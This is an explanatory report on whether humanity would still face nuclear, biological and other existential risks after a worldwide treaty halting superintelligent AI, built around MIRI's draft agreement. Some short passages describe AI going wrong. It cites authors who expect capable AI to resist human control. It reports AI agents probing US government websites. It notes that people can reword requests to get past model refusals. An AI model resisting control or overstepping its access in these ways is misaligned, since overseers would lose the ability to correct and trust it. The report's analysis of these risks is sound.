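# Would a humanity that coordinated to halt unfriendly AI still be vulnerable to other existential technologies?

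## The question and what "still vulnerable" can mean

An existential technology is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. The usual candidates are nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced AI. This report asks whether humanity would still be vulnerable to other existential technologies if the world's governments agreed to stop developing AI that could destroy humanity, and the agreement held. Some people expect that a civilisation capable of this could deal with the other dangerous technologies too. Others think that something else could still destroy it.

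Unfriendly AI is AI that is far more capable than humans and has goals that conflict with human survival or flourishing. The term is the older name for misaligned superintelligence and does not imply malice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organisation that studies this danger. In a discussion it summarised (MIRI 2014), its research fellow Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that maximises the number of smiling faces instead of human happiness, and so fills the universe with smiling faces. Two other participants, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (who now runs the AI company Anthropic), found that class of failure implausible.

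The same conflict can arise in less exotic ways. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, expect capable AI systems to compete with people for scarce resources and to resist human attempts to control them, whatever their final goals. They add that even without superintelligence, millions of AI systems of roughly human ability might be dangerous enough if they were in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy. If they are right, a ban on superintelligence alone would still allow systems that could pose this danger.

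### The imagined world

A halt is a worldwide, enforced stop to the development of AI more capable than an agreed limit, with existing weaker systems still in use. Since 2023, one of MIRI's main objectives has been an agreement of roughly this kind, in which the major governments would halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

A successful halt would leave most existing technology in place. Translation programs and coding assistants would still run, and chip factories would still operate under whatever supervision the treaty imposed. Gene-synthesis companies, missile silos and chemical plants would remain, as would the textbooks that explain how to train a large model. People would stay below the treaty's limit on AI only because they had agreed to or because inspectors stopped them.

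Cappelen and colleagues offer a useful way to place this world among the alternatives. They start with an argument that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives AI if either premise is false, and Cappelen and colleagues identify two main ways each could be false.

| Survival story | Does extremely powerful AI ever exist? | Why AI does not destroy humanity |
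|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | No | The science proves too hard |
| Cultural plateau | No | Humanity bans the research |
| Alignment | Yes | The goals of the AI systems give them no reason to |
| Oversight | Yes | People can reliably detect and disable the systems that would |

The halt is a cultural plateau. In a technical plateau, humanity would be just as free of unfriendly AI, but by luck. Nobody would have had to agree to anything, so there would be no new institutions and no practice in using them. In the alignment and oversight stories, a superintelligence may exist, and it might or might not help with other dangers. Cappelen and colleagues set a low bar for alignment. An AI that cares only about obscure mathematics and leaves people alone would clear it, yet do nothing about a pandemic. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to protect humanity from other technologies is assuming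 something much more demanding, an AI that wants people to flourish and acts on it.

Bans also vary in scope. The mildest that Cappelen and colleagues consider allows fairly powerful systems and forbids anything stronger, which is the halt as defined here, though they worry that the line will be fuzzy. A more radical ban would forbid all machine learning, and the most radical would forbid artificial computation, for instance by outlawing programming languages. The scope also affects hazards other than AI, since a world without computers would presumably lose a good deal of modern biology, including some of the dangerous part, while the mildest ban would leave nearly all of it in place.

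They also want the ban to protect humanity for thousands of years, and conclude that it must be an equilibrium, a state that the parties have no sufficient reason to leave. They see three obstacles to reaching one: there is no global consensus that AI is an existential threat, the temptations to build it are strong, and nobody in the race gains safety by stopping alone. In the question, humanity has already overcome all three, through some mix of treaties, taboos and control over chips.

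Humanity could have come to halt unfriendly AI by quite different routes, and Cappelen and colleagues imagine several. The public might reason its way to a ban. Rulers might impose one because advanced AI would threaten their own position. AI systems might persuade people to accept one, or accidents might frighten everyone into it. These routes could all end in the same treaty, but a government that signed after one terrible accident would not necessarily have become better at spotting the next danger in advance.

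Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection, and ask how likely each is to work if the ones before it have failed. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, AI destroys humanity with probability 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The cultural plateau, the second layer, saves humanity in 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, of cases. But this calculation covers only destruction by AI. They acknowledge that humanity must also survive nuclear war and pandemics to reach the far future, and leave that correction to the reader. It could be large. If something else later destroyed humanity in one in five of the cultural-plateau cases (a figure chosen only for illustration), the overall chance of survival would fall by 5 percentage points, nearly as much as the 6.25 points lost to AI.

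### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002, and Toby Ord later defined existential risk by its threat to "humanity's longterm potential". Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, point out that both men's definitions take in more than extinction. A collapse from which society never recovers would count, as would a permanent dystopia or permanent stagnation. (On that standard a halt that never ended might itself qualify, if most of what humanity could become depended on advanced AI.)

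An existential catastrophe differs from other global disasters in that humanity never recovers from it. Bostrom's 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, gives a world war fought with conventional weapons as an example of a horrible event that humanity could eventually recover from. A change in the climate so severe that civilisation collapses and nobody ever rebuilds it would be an existential catastrophe.

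This distinction has confused even people who work on these risks. In *01-16-2014 conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took "existential risk" to mean events that kill everyone more or less at once. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky meant anything that leaves humanity drastically short of its potential. According to *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, MIRI's summary of the same meeting, the confusion took up much of the first nine pages of the transcript.

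Apart from the confusion, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much the distinction between existential and merely global catastrophes matters. Karnofsky thought it was not a big deal. He argued that fast growth in living standards is recent and poorly understood, so any disaster of unprecedented size might end it permanently. Yudkowsky answered that a 90% chance of losing the whole future differs from a 1% chance by a factor of ninety. They roughly agreed about particular cases. Karnofsky drew pie charts for bioterrorism and climate change, each with a large area for global catastrophe and a thin slice for existential risk, and Yudkowsky accepted both. For climate change, he described the slice as the part "where we fall down and never climb up again".

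This report is about that thin slice. If a pandemic killed two hundred million people in a world that had halted unfriendly AI, it would be one of the worst events in history but not an existential catastrophe. The survivors might reasonably feel that the halt had not made them much safer. Karnofsky's point still holds in part, because nobody can say with much confidence in advance which catastrophes would be existential, and a badly damaged world may be worse at handling whatever comes next.

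According to Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, Ord's list of the sources of existential risk includes asteroids and other natural events, nuclear weapons, biological threats, environmental damage, unaligned AI, and future risks that nobody has identified yet. A perfect halt would remove only unaligned AI, but that is a large risk, since Ord put the chance of it causing an existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in ten.

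A halt that freezes AI at some level keeps the weaker systems in use, with whatever risks they carry, and these systems can make the remaining hazards worse. Ord uses "existential risk factor" for a condition that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might push the combatants towards nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen propose that AI of the kind that already existed in 2022 can act as such a factor through its effects on information and on the balance of power between states, companies and citizens. This is a hypothesis about causal routes, and they do not measure how much danger those routes add.

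### Three meanings of "still vulnerable"

Someone who calls the halted world "still vulnerable" could be making any of these claims:

- The arrangements for AI do not reach some other hazard. This is an *uncovered hazard*.
- Humanity is less safe than it would be with an aligned superintelligence. This is a *safety shortfall*.
- Some hazard exists that no coordination could stop. This is an *unstoppable hazard*.

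"Coordination" here means cooperation among humans, with the tools that they could have under a halt.

An uncovered hazard may still be stoppable. Suppose that the halt relies on inspectors who count AI chips. A company sells machines that print DNA to order, and a customer uses one to make a lethal virus. The chip inspectors have no reason to visit him, so the virus is an uncovered hazard. Now suppose that a second agreement would have prevented the attack by obliging every seller to check its customers and build in a lock against dangerous sequences. Then coordination could have stopped the virus, but nobody had organised it. An unstoppable hazard, however, is always uncovered, because if no coordination at all can stop it, the arrangements for AI cannot stop it either.

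A safety shortfall is relative, so even a very safe world can have one. If the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe were one in a million under the halt and one in a billion under an aligned superintelligence, there would be a shortfall, but few people would worry about it. Cappelen and colleagues grant in a footnote that sophisticated AI may reduce the chance that something else destroys humanity, even as it raises the chance that AI does. A comparison with an *aligned* superintelligence counts only the reduction, because it assumes that alignment has succeeded. A hazard that humans could not stop produces a shortfall only if a superintelligence could stop it.

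"Vulnerable" also has a narrower technical use. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom proposes that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become much stronger. His hypothesis therefore does not require the hazard to be unstoppable.

### The two arguments

The carry-over argument is that coordinating successfully on AI makes humanity better able to control other dangerous technologies. A world that had stopped unfriendly AI would have new institutions, inspection methods and safety standards, and leaders who took such dangers seriously would have gained influence. They could then use all of this against the next hazard.

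The undefeated-hazard argument is the claim that some hazard could destroy even a civilisation that coordinates well. Coordination protects people by getting them to hold back, keep watch and respond together. Some technology might be so easy to use, so fast or so unexpected that even doing all this well would not be enough.

An idea close to the carry-over argument came up in the 2014 conversation, though not about an AI treaty. Yudkowsky described the Center for Applied Rationality, a group that teaches reasoning skills, as a "generalized weird emergencies handler", meaning that the skills needed for one strange danger would be available for others. Karnofsky thought the world had been getting better at handling such emergencies as it grew richer. Yudkowsky agreed that wealth should help, other things being equal, but wanted to see evidence that it had. His example was the letter warning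 about nuclear chain reactions that the physicist Leó Szilárd arranged to send to President Roosevelt with Einstein's signature. Yudkowsky doubted that a president in 2014 would even have read it.

The carry-over argument and the undefeated-hazard argument can both be true. Suppose humanity can now control three of ten dangerous technologies, and after the halt it learns to control nine. Success with AI has then carried over to six more technologies, which is a great improvement, but the tenth would still kill everyone if built, however well people cooperated. The disagreement worth having is therefore about how many of the ten a halt would help with and how likely it is that anyone ever builds the tenth.

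## What a worldwide halt would build and what it would leave in place

The carry-over argument depends on what governments would have to build to enforce a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, is the most detailed plan. It drafts a treaty of fifteen articles and explains the reasoning behind each one. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict before training whether a new model could do this, so the treaty's rules apply to things inspectors can count or check, mainly computation and chips.

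### Limits on training

Developers build a modern AI model by training it, which means running a program that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it performs better. They measure the computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Scher and colleagues propose these limits:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
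- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology.
- For a model that already existed when the treaty began, further training is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

The last limit exists because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are free to download, so no government could take them back, but the limit could stop people from improving them much.

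The ban therefore starts below the amount of training compute that developers had already used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and guessing too high could be fatal.

### Finding and watching the chips

Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and put it under monitoring. The H100 is made by the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory might own.

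The 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters follows from the limits on training. One H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Using 8-bit precision doubles that, but a real training run keeps the chips busy only about half the time, so the two effects cancel. Sixteen chips therefore perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, they would take a little over seven days to reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the treaty's outright ban begins.

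Each government would keep a register of its monitored chips, with their locations and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. The government would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until an official certified their destruction. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, though small owners might have to house theirs in a shared facility and use them remotely.

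A data centre with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, partly because it uses a great deal of electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to be quite difficult below 100. The legal threshold is 16 chips, well within that difficult range.

New chips would be easier to control because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to the data centre. Any factory where they could not do this would have to stop making AI chips.

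Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, or rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. They could also insist on slow network cables, which would make it hard to train a new model but still allow the chips to run a finished one, because training requires chips to exchange far more data. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

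### Restricting research

These limits would not hold for long if researchers kept finding more efficient ways to train AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years it would have fallen by a factor of 81, so a developer would need only about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP to match what now takes 10²⁴. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could perform that much computation in nine days.

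The agreement would therefore restrict research as well. An international office would sort sensitive work into "controlled" research, which governments would monitor, and "banned" research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. The restrictions would cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading a training run over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal.

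To check compliance, officials would interview researchers and track where they worked, and some organisations would have auditors on their premises. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. They think intelligence services would probably notice a large secret project. A few researchers with ordinary computers and an unconventional idea would be much harder to catch. This also weakens the carry-over argument, because some other dangerous technologies may need only a few people and common equipment.

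### Who would run it, and what would happen to violators

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would run the registers, coordinate monitoring and test newly trained models to see whether the limits were still low enough. In an emergency, the body's director could lower a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

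Any member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. If the council agreed, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Because the council would decide by consensus, the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. To make up for this, both would keep spying on each other and promise not to interfere with satellites and other remote surveillance. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

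A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could take "Protective Actions" (the draft's term), which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Members could also take these actions against countries outside the agreement. A member could leave only after giving a year's notice and handing over or disabling its large chip clusters.

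The plan does not depend on who governs it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by If Anyone Builds It as an online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, sets the same limits on training but gives power to a 15-seat council and an annual conference of all members. The council would take most decisions by majority vote, so a single great power could not block an inspection.

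### Which parts could serve for other technologies

Every part of the agreement is meant to halt unfriendly AI, and governments could use only some parts for other purposes.

| Part of the halt | What it would consist of | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on computation | Rules at 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP | AI only |
| Chip registers | Locations and serial numbers of chips in large clusters | AI only |
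| Control of chip production | Inspectors at factories, permits for sales of equipment | AI only |
| Checks on chip use | Cameras, power readings, slow cables, repeated workloads | Mostly AI |
| Inspectors | Trained teams and a procedure for entering sites at short notice | General |
| Intelligence sharing | A trusted office for secret reports, and protection for whistleblowers | General |
| A body that updates technical limits | Experts who can change a rule in days | General |
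| Experience of restricting research | Classifying projects, interviewing scientists, penalties | General |
| Enforcement | Sanctions, and force as a last resort | General |

"General" in this table means only that the method could work elsewhere, not that anyone would have permission to use it. Inspectors could pass on only information relevant to the agreement, so an inspector who found a suspicious biology laboratory might have no right to report it through the treaty's channels. Protective Actions could be used only to prevent superintelligence. The staff would mostly be chip engineers and machine-learning researchers, who would know how to run an inspection but would need colleagues with quite different training to inspect a laboratory.

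The mandate could be easy to change on paper. The Executive Council can amend the agreement by consensus, so two governments could extend it to other technologies, such as gene synthesis. But the power to amend exists to serve the agreement's own purposes, and other countries might object to having their laboratories inspected because Washington and Beijing had agreed to it. The 15-seat version would be slower to agree but perhaps easier for those countries to accept.

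Scher and colleagues write that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technologies, and that superintelligence is an exception. They hope governments would use the halt to build "global safety coordination systems capable of rapid response to emerging risks", but none of the fifteen articles sets up such a system.

### How far away a halt is

By December 2026 many people in AI wanted the means to slow it down, but no government had agreed to a limit. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, among them OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, so that a slowdown would be possible if people later wanted one. This is more cautious than the request to slow AI development described in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's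 biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The signatories also noted that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, which is one of the obstacles Cappelen and colleagues identified.

Some companies have paused work voluntarily. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its AI agents probed US government websites. But by November, according to the commentator Zvi in *AI #195*, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Anthropic and Google had new models of their own.

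The companies have also made offers that could help with a later agreement. In *AI #197*, Zvi writes that OpenAI has begun letting some outside evaluators work inside the company. It has also published how well its base models predict text and suggested using this measure to pace the whole field. In late September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and sets no limit on training.

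The United States and China have got as far as talking. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments also promised a direct channel for reporting AI incidents, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

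At the summit, Trump and China's president Xi Jinping agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains that promise. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Three days before the leaders met, his Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

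Scher and colleagues sketch stages by which the two countries might reach the agreement, which roughly show how far they still have to go. The early stages include a joint declaration, secure communication channels, tracking of chips within each country and advance notice of large training runs. Later, the two governments would test verification methods together and negotiate limits before bringing the full agreement into force. The incident channel belongs to the early stages. Neither government has publicly committed to giving advance notice of training runs, let alone to capping them.

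There are some reasons to think the gap could close. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, whatever American politicians say. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. MIRI adds that political will can appear suddenly, for instance after a frightening accident. In December 2026, however, a halt was still hypothetical, and a government that wanted one would have lacked most of the machinery to carry it out.

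### The AI that would remain

Scher and colleagues would leave existing AI in use to preserve its benefits and give countries a reason to join. The halted world would therefore still have whatever AI existed when the halt began, and AI capabilities have risen quickly. When they wrote, they judged that existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that a later start would make monitoring harder, because inspectors can detect the training of a new model far more easily than the misuse of an old one. If a model could already cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would also have to supervise its use, which the draft agreement mostly does not provide for.

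AI systems at the end of 2026 could do advanced scientific work. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. In early December, several large technology companies and the US government urged a rapid change to new encryption after advances in code-breaking. The proof itself endangers no one, but a halt that began that month would leave millions of people with access to this kind of research ability.

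The remaining systems could also improve somewhat under the treaty. Users might find better ways to prompt an old model, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge could make it much better at some important task. Developers could still give existing models up to 10²³ FLOP of further training. They could also keep building specialised models for drug discovery and other sciences, sometimes above the main limit if the Coalition Technical Body approved. This would help disease researchers, but some of the same knowledge may also help someone who wants to make a disease worse.

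The best direct test of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology found little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt practical tasks resembling those in virology, using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it, so AI made no detectable difference to the main result.

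Those percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot in 2025 did not turn an average beginner into a virologist. It does not show how much a late-2026 model would help, or what a trained biologist could do with one.

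Developers were more worried about skilled users. In its June 2026 system card (a report on abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework. Both companies were judging their own products, and they use different thresholds.

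The public versions of such models refuse many dangerous requests, but Scher and colleagues note that people can fairly easily find wording that gets around a refusal. If a halt lasted for decades, somebody would have to keep repairing the safeguards on old models, and nobody could do this for models that anyone can download.

### Whether smaller harms could add up

Even if none of these systems could cause an existential catastrophe alone, their effects might combine. Scher and colleagues list several dangers from AI that is still only a tool, including economic disruption, mass surveillance and pressure on governments to strike first in a war. They think humanity could probably survive such disasters. But a society might have to survive several at once, and each might leave it less able to deal with the next. Suppose AI-written propaganda has taught half a country to distrust its health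 officials, and automation has cut the tax revenue that pays for its hospitals. A pandemic the country could once have contained might then get out of control.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a related argument that existing AI is a risk factor for other catastrophes. Rendall and colleagues argue more specifically that military automation shortens the time for decisions in a crisis, and that AI short of superintelligence may miss things that people would grasp intuitively. A cyberattack could also compromise one side's weapons without its knowledge, so that both sides went to war expecting to win. A halt on training would leave much of this risk in place, since armies could keep installing the systems they already had. The promise about human involvement in military decisions would address part of the problem if both countries kept it.

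A halt would also give people time to adapt, which is a serious reply to the accumulation argument. If attackers' AI stopped improving, defenders could use the same AI to find and repair weaknesses in their software, and might eventually get ahead. Voters and officials could learn to recognise forged evidence. Scher and colleagues themselves think that defenders may one day secure all critical computer systems, and that the danger is greatest before then. They are less hopeful about biology, where an attack may be cheap and a good defence too difficult to build.

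## The argument that success with AI would carry over

Some of the systems governments built to halt unfriendly AI, such as inspection teams and secret reporting channels, could also help against other dangers. The carry-over argument assumes that governments would use them for this.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument came up in a debate about how much coordination matters. In *Absent coordination, future technology will cause human extinction*, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish (2020) uses Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are useful technologies, and grey ones bring both benefit and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. Ladish argues that if research continues and the world stays uncoordinated, somebody will eventually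 draw a black ball.

One of Ladish's reasons is that governments build terrible weapons for fear that a rival will build them first. Physicists gave this fear as their reason for building the atomic bomb and later the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union produced large quantities of anthrax, plague and smallpox because it feared the United States might have a similar programme. As far as he knows, the American programme was never comparably large.

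His other reason applies even if everyone means well. Suppose, for illustration, that ten laboratories could each run an experiment that would be disastrous, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. This is the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic judge decides for everyone. If the laboratories agreed to wait until most of them thought the experiment safe, they would remove nearly all of that danger.

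On this view, existential risk comes from dangerous technology combined with poor coordination, so better coordination should reduce it. But Ladish says coordination is "not sufficient", because people also have to know which technologies to avoid. Even if every country shared its intelligence and enforced common laws, somebody could still accidentally create a technology that destroys civilization. His example is a particle accelerator that might set off a chain reaction and destroy all life. No international body checks new technologies for such dangers, so only the laboratory's own safety process and its staff's wish to stay alive would prevent this.

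A reader commenting on Ladish's essay imagined five situations: humanity builds friendly AI, builds unfriendly AI, gives up research altogether, coordinates to avoid unfriendly AI without knowing how to build the friendly kind, or carries on uncoordinated as it does now. The commenter thought some other technology could wipe humanity out only in the last two. This overlooks the nuclear weapons that a world without research would still have. If humanity had coordinated to avoid unfriendly AI, the commenter expected that people would have become better at coordinating, that those who care about existential risk would hold powerful positions, and that standards and precedents would exist. Anything that destroyed such a world "would have to be really hard to coordinate around". Ladish replied that this sounded roughly right.

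Ladish was more worried about the uncoordinated world. He thought slower progress in computer hardware might delay superintelligence, and that other technologies could become dangerous in the meantime. A halt would also delay superintelligence, though deliberately, while biology kept advancing. The halted world would be safer than the one Ladish feared only if its coordination extended beyond AI.

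The commenter's reasoning has three main premises:

- Institutions: a halt would create organisations that could help control other dangerous technologies.
- Standards: a halt would set rules and precedents that governments would apply to those technologies.
- Leaders: a halt would give power to people who would use it against those dangers too.

Each premise would give the conclusion some support on its own, so a critic has to weaken all three.

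### Institutions

The treaty's chip inspectors would not be much use against bioterrorists, because someone growing a virus in a small laboratory might own nothing the inspectors were trained to notice. Soares writes in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that the solutions for superintelligence are "quite different" from those for AI-enabled bioterrorism.

Soares was writing about campaigning, where some people who fear superintelligence prefer to talk in public about chatbots helping bioterrorists. He has watched friends in policy do this for years, and as far as he can tell it has achieved nothing that would prevent superintelligence. He thinks the world is extremely unlikely to respond adequately to superintelligence by accident. If the reverse is also true, a world organised around AI chips would be extremely unlikely to develop an adequate defence against engineered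 viruses by accident.

Soares's friends hoped that talk about one danger would lead to action on another. The carry-over argument has an advantage over theirs, because after a halt governments would already have a working treaty, with a staff and a budget. Soares also grants that the solutions overlap somewhat. Much of the overlap would be in procedure, such as how to enter a site at short notice or how rival intelligence services can share a tip without exposing their sources. Negotiators of a treaty on viruses would need new rules and different experts, but they could copy these procedures and would have an example to show that such a treaty can work.

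This reply supports a weaker version of the premise. The institutions would probably make a second treaty quicker and easier to negotiate, but until that treaty was in place, they would give little protection against the hazard it was meant to cover.

A halt might also free talented people to work on other problems. In the January 2014 conversation that MIRI published, Karnofsky said that as society solves problems, "people go down the list". He thought Bill Gates might have been working on global catastrophic risks if Africa had had fewer health problems. But a halt, unlike the eradication of a disease, would never be finished. Someone would have to keep counting chips every year, and the best inspectors and diplomats might spend their whole careers on that work.

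### Standards

A halt could set the precedent that governments may stop a profitable line of research before it has killed anyone. That would be a change from existing rules, which Ladish notes focus on technologies already known to threaten human life, with far less attention given to entirely new or obscure ones.

However, the precedent might be very narrow. Scher and colleagues defend their ban on superintelligence as an exception to the rule that bans are a poor way to handle technology. If governments signed on that understanding, a biotechnology company facing new restrictions would cite it against them. Soares advises campaigners to argue about superintelligence on its own terms, and a public that accepted a halt for those reasons might also see AI as a special case. The technical rules would not help either, since a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would not restrict work in a virology laboratory.

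The limit on AI was set low at first because nobody knew where the danger began, and this approach could carry over to other technologies. Regulators could likewise start with strict limits on a new class of virus experiments and relax them as they learned more. A parliament that had accepted this reasoning once might accept it more readily the next time.

Whether halting AI would change the standards applied to other technologies would depend on how the halt came about. People who banned AI after a disaster might conclude only that they should act after disasters. The premise about standards is therefore weaker than the one about institutions, because governments would have hired inspectors whatever their reason for the halt.

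### Leaders

Ladish points out that everyone can name famous inventors, but he doubts anyone has heard of a risk analyst who prevented a dangerous technology. This counts against the idea that safety-minded leaders would gain influence. If the halt worked, the disaster would never come, and after a few quiet years voters might decide that the people who warned of it had exaggerated. Their rivals could then win elections by promising to lift the restrictions.

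On the other hand, a worldwide treaty is a much more visible achievement than a risk analyst's report. The politicians who negotiated it could take credit for an agreement between rival powers, even with people who had never believed in the danger. The officials who ran it would keep their posts and their access to ministers for as long as it lasted.

The people who succeeded with AI might still not be the right people for the next danger. The early discussions show that people who worry about AI often worry about other technologies too, but may not study them closely. In January 2014, Yudkowsky asked Karnofsky how much money he would need to control before he tried to fund "bioterror, nanotech and AI risk type stuff", treating them as one group. Karnofsky answered that it was less than was already held by Good Ventures, a foundation that worked closely with GiveWell. But Muehlhauser and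 colleagues recorded Yudkowsky saying that he had not looked in much detail at whether 10,000 survivors could repopulate the Earth, because he did not think the problem lay there. That was reasonable for someone who expected AI to be the main danger, but it would be a weakness in someone responsible for preparing the world for pandemics.

A ruler who had banned advanced AI to protect his own position would be a worse case, because he would have power and no particular interest in safety.

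### Whether AI is the hardest case

The commenter on Ladish's essay was also optimistic because AI seems unusually hard to coordinate on. Nobody knows where the dangerous region begins, and systems close to it are likely to be very profitable. AI also consists entirely of information, so people can easily copy and hide it. If humanity could control AI, it should be able to control easier technologies.

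These are good reasons, but they leave out the chips needed to train a powerful new model. Training takes thousands of advanced chips, and the few companies that make them are easy to find. In this respect AI is more like the hydrogen bomb than a virus, although anyone with a copy of a finished model can hide it on a disk.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could build a hydrogen bomb, a new biological weapon or a deadly AI in a basement without their material purchases or energy use setting off alarms. That is plausible for the bomb and for training a large model by current methods. It is much less plausible for biological weapons, because the equipment is smaller and has many ordinary uses.

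AI may be harder to control than other technologies because so many people want it, but easier because of the equipment it needs. Halting it would show that governments can give up a technology that many people want, but not that they can find a small laboratory working on another dangerous technology.

### Two routes from a halt to safety

The three premises describe a causal route, in which the halt creates capacities that people use again. Even if it created none, the halt would be evidence that humanity was already capable. Capable civilisations are more likely to achieve a worldwide halt, and they are probably better at handling other dangers too.

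The same two routes explain why a woman who has just finished a marathon is probably fitter than average. Training made her fitter, but unfit people seldom finish marathons, so finishing is also evidence that she was fairly fit before she started training. Only the effect of training is a health reason to enter a marathon. Likewise, a government deciding whether to seek a halt should count only the causal route among its benefits, while someone judging how safe the world is after a successful halt should count both.

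Some invented numbers show how strong the evidence could be. Suppose that of 1,000 possible worlds, 200 are capable and 800 are weak, and that capable worlds halt AI half the time and weak worlds 5% of the time. Then 100 capable worlds and 40 weak ones halt AI. Learning that a halt has succeeded therefore raises the chance of being in a capable world from 20% to 100 in 140, or about 71%.

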